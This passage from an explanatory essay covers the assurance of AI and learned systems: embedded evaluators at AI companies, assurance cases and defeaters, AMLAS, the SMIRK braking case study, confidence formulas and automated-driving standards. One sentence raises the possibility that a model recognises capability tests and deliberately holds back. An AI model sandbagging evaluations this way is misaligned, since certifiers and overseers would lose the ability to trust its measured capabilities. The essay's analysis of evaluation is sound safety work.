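Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented evidence cannot support a broad claim about how such a system will behave in service. They think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. Testers might show that an agent works within a limited set of missions, that its steps were right as well as its result, that it obeys constraints which software enforces while the agent runs (Huang's gate is a small example), and that its behaviour varies between runs by a known amount.

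Under one proposal, commanders must keep renewing the decision to use an agent, because some evidence can come only from service. Where nobody can produce evidence, the proposal calls for the remaining uncertainty to have a named owner and an expiry condition. This makes the gap in evidence visible, but it makes the system safer only if somebody will actually withdraw it when that condition is met.

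They identify human supervision as another weakened assumption but do not assess how to test it. This gap is serious because military promises about AI depend heavily on a person being in charge. An operator with seconds to approve a plan by several agents may be unable to judge it, and testing the agents alone would not reveal this.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders who can only send questions to a model usually cannot examine its internal activity, check whether the test questions were in its training data or find out which safeguards were running. They also depend on the developer's account of much of the evidence. For example, in the system card it published with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that external testing by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, was consistent with one of the company's own assessments.

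In autumn 2026 two companies gave evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

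These arrangements are a partial return to process evidence. An evaluator with enough access could check how many versions a team tested, whether it left out bad results, and whether the tested safeguards match those in the product.

The limits on publication matter because most people who rely on the models will see only the published report. A redaction may protect a trade secret or remove detail a reader needs to judge a finding, and a delayed report may appear after millions of people have started using the model. Evaluators could reduce the problem with redactions by stating whether any of them changes their conclusions. The comparison with bank examiners also overstates the evaluators' authority, because bank examiners have legal powers, whereas these evaluators work under agreements with the companies they examine.

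## Combining the evidence into one argument

Even an evaluator with full access to a company would have only test scores, audit logs, proofs and incident reports, each supporting a narrow claim under its own assumptions. Somebody then has to decide whether this evidence, taken together, justifies approval. An assurance case is a written argument that connects the evidence to the claim the certifier cares about, so that other people can check the reasoning as well as the results. The National Research Council proposed one version, the "dependability case", in 2007.

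### Claims, side claims and defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such cases for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. In their scheme, a claim is a statement that the system, or part of it, has some property. Evidence is factual, such as a test result, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. A claim that the developer makes without support is an assumption.

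The top claim for the "No entry" sign detector might be that the crew gets an alert in at least 4,999 of every 5,000 approaches to a sign. No single piece of evidence covers the whole claim, so the developer splits it into three smaller ones: the camera delivers usable images, the network and the counting rule confirm the sign, and the alert reaches the pilots in time. A trial of 15,000 approaches without a missed confirmation would support the claim about the network and the counting rule.

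Each step also needs a reason to think it is valid, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim. Here, one side claim would be that the 15,000 approaches resemble those the aircraft will make. Another would be that the smaller claims cover everything between the sign and the crew. Holloway and Graydon found few such reasons in DO-178C.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a recording of the detector repeatedly missing a sign in fog. An undercutting defeater, such as the discovery that all 15,000 approaches took place at one airport, weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false. The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, narrow the claim, or leave the doubt on record for the certifier to accept or reject.

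### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS is a University of York method for building such a case for a learned component. It grew out of the argument patterns that Picardi and colleagues published in 2020. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the developer adds its evidence to a ready-made piece of argument. For the sign detector, the stages would be as follows.

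1. *Scope.* The team decides which part of the system's safety depends on the network, given the counting rule and the pilots. The top claim is that the network meets the requirements this gives it, in the stated environment.
2. *Safety requirements.* The team turns those requirements into measurable ones for performance and robustness. The measures should reflect harm: Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. Experts or simulations then check that a network meeting these requirements would make the system safe.
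3. *Data.* The team states what makes the images relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. It collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. The people who gather the verification images look for realistic ways to make the network fail, and the developers never see the images.
4. *Learning.* The developers train the network, test it on the internal set and keep a log of why they chose its type and settings.
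5. *Verification.* People independent of the developers check every safety requirement by testing, proof or both. If they use a proof, they must also justify why the property they proved represents the requirement.
6. *Deployment.* The team joins the network to the rest of the system and tests realistic scenarios. It lists the errors it expects from the network, and shows that the system will notice them and respond safely.

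AMLAS separates the argument that the network meets its requirements from the arguments for trusting the data and the training. A reviewer can therefore accept a test score as accurate and still reject the data behind it. The method covers only the learned component, and mainly models trained in advance on labelled examples. It assumes that somebody has already identified the right safety requirements for the whole system. Other guidance has to supply the argument that the component stays safe in use.

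### SMIRK, a complete published case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system, and published everything, including the code, the images and the argument. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car will hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, a second network, the anomaly check, compresses that part of the image and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data, so SMIRK doesn't brake. The check is needed because unnecessary braking can also kill people, and a driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

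The operating domain is deliberately small. It is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Borg and colleagues used three of the simulator's eight human figures for development, two for internal tests and the other three for verification, which a separate company led. The verification set had 208,884 images.

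| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With the anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

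The independent testers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but it did not meet them as written. The requirement for runs of five images allows two or more misses in 1 percent of runs, but the testers allowed 3 percent. Under the written limit, the network alone fails on false detections and the complete component fails on repeated misses.

The anomaly check added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 92 percent of them involved one figure, a construction worker. Adding the check raised his miss rate from 0.08 percent of images to 3.8 percent. The check probably treated him as an anomaly because none of the three figures used for development wore work clothes. Borg and colleagues' log of known weaknesses includes distant children and partly hidden pedestrians, but not the construction worker. A car that is slower to recognise road workers has a serious fault, and a certifier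 could find it by comparing two rows of the published results.

Borg and colleagues also tested the whole SMIRK system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. It braked in all of them and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, the car hit a pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second after starting at 16. The car and the pedestrian began 20 metres apart and were closing at about 19 metres per second, which left roughly a second for braking. Hard braking for a second should reduce a car's speed by several metres per second. They report that SMIRK "barely reduces the speed" but don't explain why.

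The 25 encounters can't cover every pair of test conditions, although they were supposed to. Six figures and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, and each encounter covers only one of those. Four of the encounters also used a figure from the development data.

Borg and colleagues state several other limits. The simulated scenes contain only what somebody has added, so the network has seen very few things other than pedestrians. All the human figures have the same radar signature, and the anomaly check is too unreliable to use within ten metres. They still argue that the evidence is sufficient for the stated domain. But the verification set contained only three people, so its 208,884 images are weak evidence about how well the network detects anyone else.

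These problems are a reason to publish safety cases, because a certificate alone would not have shown the change from 1 to 3 percent, the construction worker or the missing pairs.

SMIRK's developers could at least define their domain and mark each answer right or wrong. For general-purpose models, Lee and colleagues describe cases that argue by comparison, for example that a model is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Such a case doesn't require a correct answer to every question, but the people or software being replaced may never have been shown to be safe. Other cases argue that a model is unable to do a particular harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. An obvious undercutting defeater is the possibility that the model recognised the tests and held back.

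### How a small doubt can dominate

A certifier who accepts a case still has some doubt about its claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows how that doubt affects a failure probability.

Suppose an assessor is 99 percent confident that a protection system fails on at most one demand in 10,000, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act. Let y be the claimed limit, 0.0001, and x the doubt, 0.01. The assessor has no further opinion about the true failure probability. The worst case consistent with this is that the probability is exactly y if the claim is true, and 1 if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

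(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy = 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001 ≈ 0.0101.

So an assessor given a claim of one failure in 10,000 can justify planning for only about one in 99. A claim of one in 100,000, with the same doubt, would hardly change that rate, but halving the doubt would nearly halve it. To plan for one in 1,000, the assessor would need 99.91 percent confidence in the original claim.

This worst case is very pessimistic because it assumes that a system that misses its target fails every time. A short run of successes rules that out. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an assessor who is 99 percent confident that the probability of failure per demand is at most 0.0005 has to plan for 0.0105. After 50 representative demands without a failure, that figure falls to 0.00057.

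More successes bring it closer to 0.0005 but never below that, because the assessor expressed no belief in any lower rate. It can fall further if the assessor also thinks the system might contain no faults at all. That belief may be reasonable for a short, formally verified program, but not for a network that got a tenth of its test images wrong.

The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England shows how regulators handle such doubts. In the early 1990s its designers wanted to claim that the software that shuts the reactor down would fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. The regulators accepted the weaker claim based on the development process and analysis of the code. Extensive testing after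 the reactor was licensed supported it.

Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody stated how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be. Using one in 1,000 as a cautious substitute for one in 10,000 may have been reasonable, but according to Bishop and colleagues' formula, it required either very high confidence or some record of successful operation.

Doubts about assumptions have the same effect. If 4,602 test demands produce no failure, an assessor can be 99 percent confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. This holds only if the demands are representative and the program that marks the results catches every failure. If the assessor has a 5 percent doubt about either condition, the guaranteed confidence drops to about 94 percent, and a million more demands of the same kind could not raise it above 95 percent.

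### When several arguments strengthen each other

When a claim depends on several smaller claims, the doubts about them can add up. If the case for the sign detector needs three smaller claims to be true and each has 5 percent doubt, the total doubt can be as high as 15 percent.

Separate arguments for the same claim can reduce doubt about it. Suppose one argument rests on tests and another on a proof, and each has a 10 percent chance of being unsound. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. The claim could still be true if both were unsound, so the chance that it is false is at most 1 percent.

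Now suppose that both arguments rely on one data set, which has a 5 percent chance of being badly flawed, and that the total doubt about each argument is still 10 percent. Flawed data would make both arguments unsound, so the chance that both are unsound is at least 5 percent. Separate flaws could also make both unsound, which raises the chance to about 5.3 percent. With a third such argument from the same data, the chance that all three are unsound would still be about 5.01 percent.

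Engineers call an argument that combines separate lines of evidence for the same claim a multi-legged argument. Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood compared it to using several versions of a program in *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003). Littlewood and David Wright then modelled a safety system whose safety case combined testing with verification, in *The Use of Multi-Legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007). In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third of its previous level, a much smaller reduction than full independence would give. In other examples, a second leg that entirely supported the claim lowered confidence in it. This can happen because a perfect result can be a reason to doubt the person or program marking the tests.

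The lines of evidence for a learned model often share the assumption that the labels are correct. A test score, a robustness proof and a simulation can all look good while the detector misses half-hidden signs, if all three follow the same mistaken labelling instructions. Driving past real signs with an observer who knows where they are would be a much better second line of evidence, even with far fewer signs.

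Hardware and software components can share weaknesses in the same way. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of learned systems that control robots, notes that backup components may share software, calibration or a power supply with the parts they protect. It also warns that separately verified parts can fail together because their assumptions conflict.

Some evidence is useful only in support of other evidence. An access log doesn't measure how often the detector misses signs, but it can remove the suspicion that the developers had seen the test images, and so raise confidence in the test result. A second test on the same images would not remove that suspicion.

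### Putting a number on confidence

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who also studied DO-178C, examined twelve proposals for calculating the confidence in a whole case. The proposals' inventors had mostly supported them with an example that gave a believable answer. Graydon and Holloway changed the details of those examples and found that every technique could also give an implausible answer.

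Averaging confidence levels can hide a serious gap in the evidence. Suppose a case covers ten hazards, with 95 percent confidence that the system handles nine of them and no evidence about the tenth. The average confidence is still 85.5 percent, even though the system may have a fatal flaw. Graydon and Holloway concluded that techniques for quantifying confidence need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

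In *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020) and *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. They first treat the argument as a logical proof, in which the top claim must follow if the lower claims and side claims are true. A case that doesn't address the tenth hazard fails at this step, however high its average.

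The developers then weigh each piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Complete structural coverage has almost no weight for the sign detector, since a good network and a useless one would both achieve it. A run of 15,000 approaches without a missed alert has a lot of weight, because a detector that missed one in 1,000 would have about three chances in ten million of completing that run. Finally, they search for defeaters, record how they resolved each one, and state which doubts remain.

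Bloomfield and Rushby also allow probabilities to pass up through the argument, but only to supplement the logical check. This answers the most damaging part of Graydon and Holloway's criticism, though somebody still has to judge whether the search for defeaters went far enough. In their 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues called calculating confidence a research topic and expected many cases to receive only a verdict of "adequate".

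I would use numbers here mainly to compare doubts.

Bishop and colleagues' formula is useful because it shows that an assessor with 1 percent doubt about a claimed failure rate should try to reduce that doubt before trying to improve the rate. But if a rule approved any case scoring above 95 percent, developers would mostly learn how to reach that score.

### Objections to assurance cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read unclear evidence in its favour. She would rather engineers try to show that it is unsafe.

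Defenders reply that a good case includes that effort. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case, which tries to refute the claim, and they held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates. Searching for defeaters helps only if the people doing it gain nothing from approval and have enough time. SMIRK's independent testers still accepted a looser limit than the written one.

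Another objection is that writing a safety case can replace analysing the hazards. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, probably because escaped fuel reached a hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years, but it missed the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the case was full of errors and that the work had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

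Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them short, and having the people who operate the equipment write them. This advice is sensible but hard to follow for learned models. Even SMIRK's safety case, which covered one pedestrian on an empty road, required 34 documents, data sets and other items.

There is also little evidence that assurance cases improve safety. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners for a 2017 NASA report, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*. Reviews and interviews can explain how a case might help, but they can't show how many accidents cases prevent. Supporters can fairly answer that DO-178C has the same problem, since nobody knows how much of aviation's good record is due to it, but this shows only that both approaches lack such evidence.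 A cheaper experiment would be to plant known flaws in a case like SMIRK's and count how many of them reviewers find.

### Standards and rules for automated driving

Regulators and standards bodies have adopted assurance cases for automated driving anyway, usually alongside audits, tests and monitoring. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and now in its third edition (2023), requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists topics the case must address but sets no minimum level of driving performance. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the case is no longer true. For a driverless taxi, one indicator could be the share of stopped school buses that it wrongly passes, and a bad reading would be a defeater (a reason to doubt the case) found in service.

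ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles more generally. It calls for safety requirements, managed data, testing, an assurance argument and measures for the period after release. As a "publicly available specification", it has an initial term of three years, so by the end of 2027 ISO must turn it into another kind of standard, withdraw it or extend it, which it can do only once.

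The United Nations rules have more legal force. A UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are two texts under separate treaties. The first is a regulation for approving vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks such rules, lists as number 185. The second is a Global Technical Regulation, which takes effect only through each country's own rule-making, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The United States belongs only to the treaty behind the second text.

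Manufacturers must write a safety case and run a safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures they use to control risk throughout a vehicle's life. UN News (2026) reports that auditors will check this system and that test environments, including simulators, must meet strict criteria for credibility. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposed technical regulation combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and requires monitoring and reporting after release.

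According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said in March that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes sense for a task as varied as driving, because a fixed list of tests would leave out most situations and manufacturers could tune their cars to pass it.

It also leaves much to the judgment of the people who review the case. The January draft required a system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). That standard doesn't specify a crash rate, so a manufacturer has to turn it into measurable claims, and an authority has to judge whether those claims are strict enough before it looks at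 the evidence for them.
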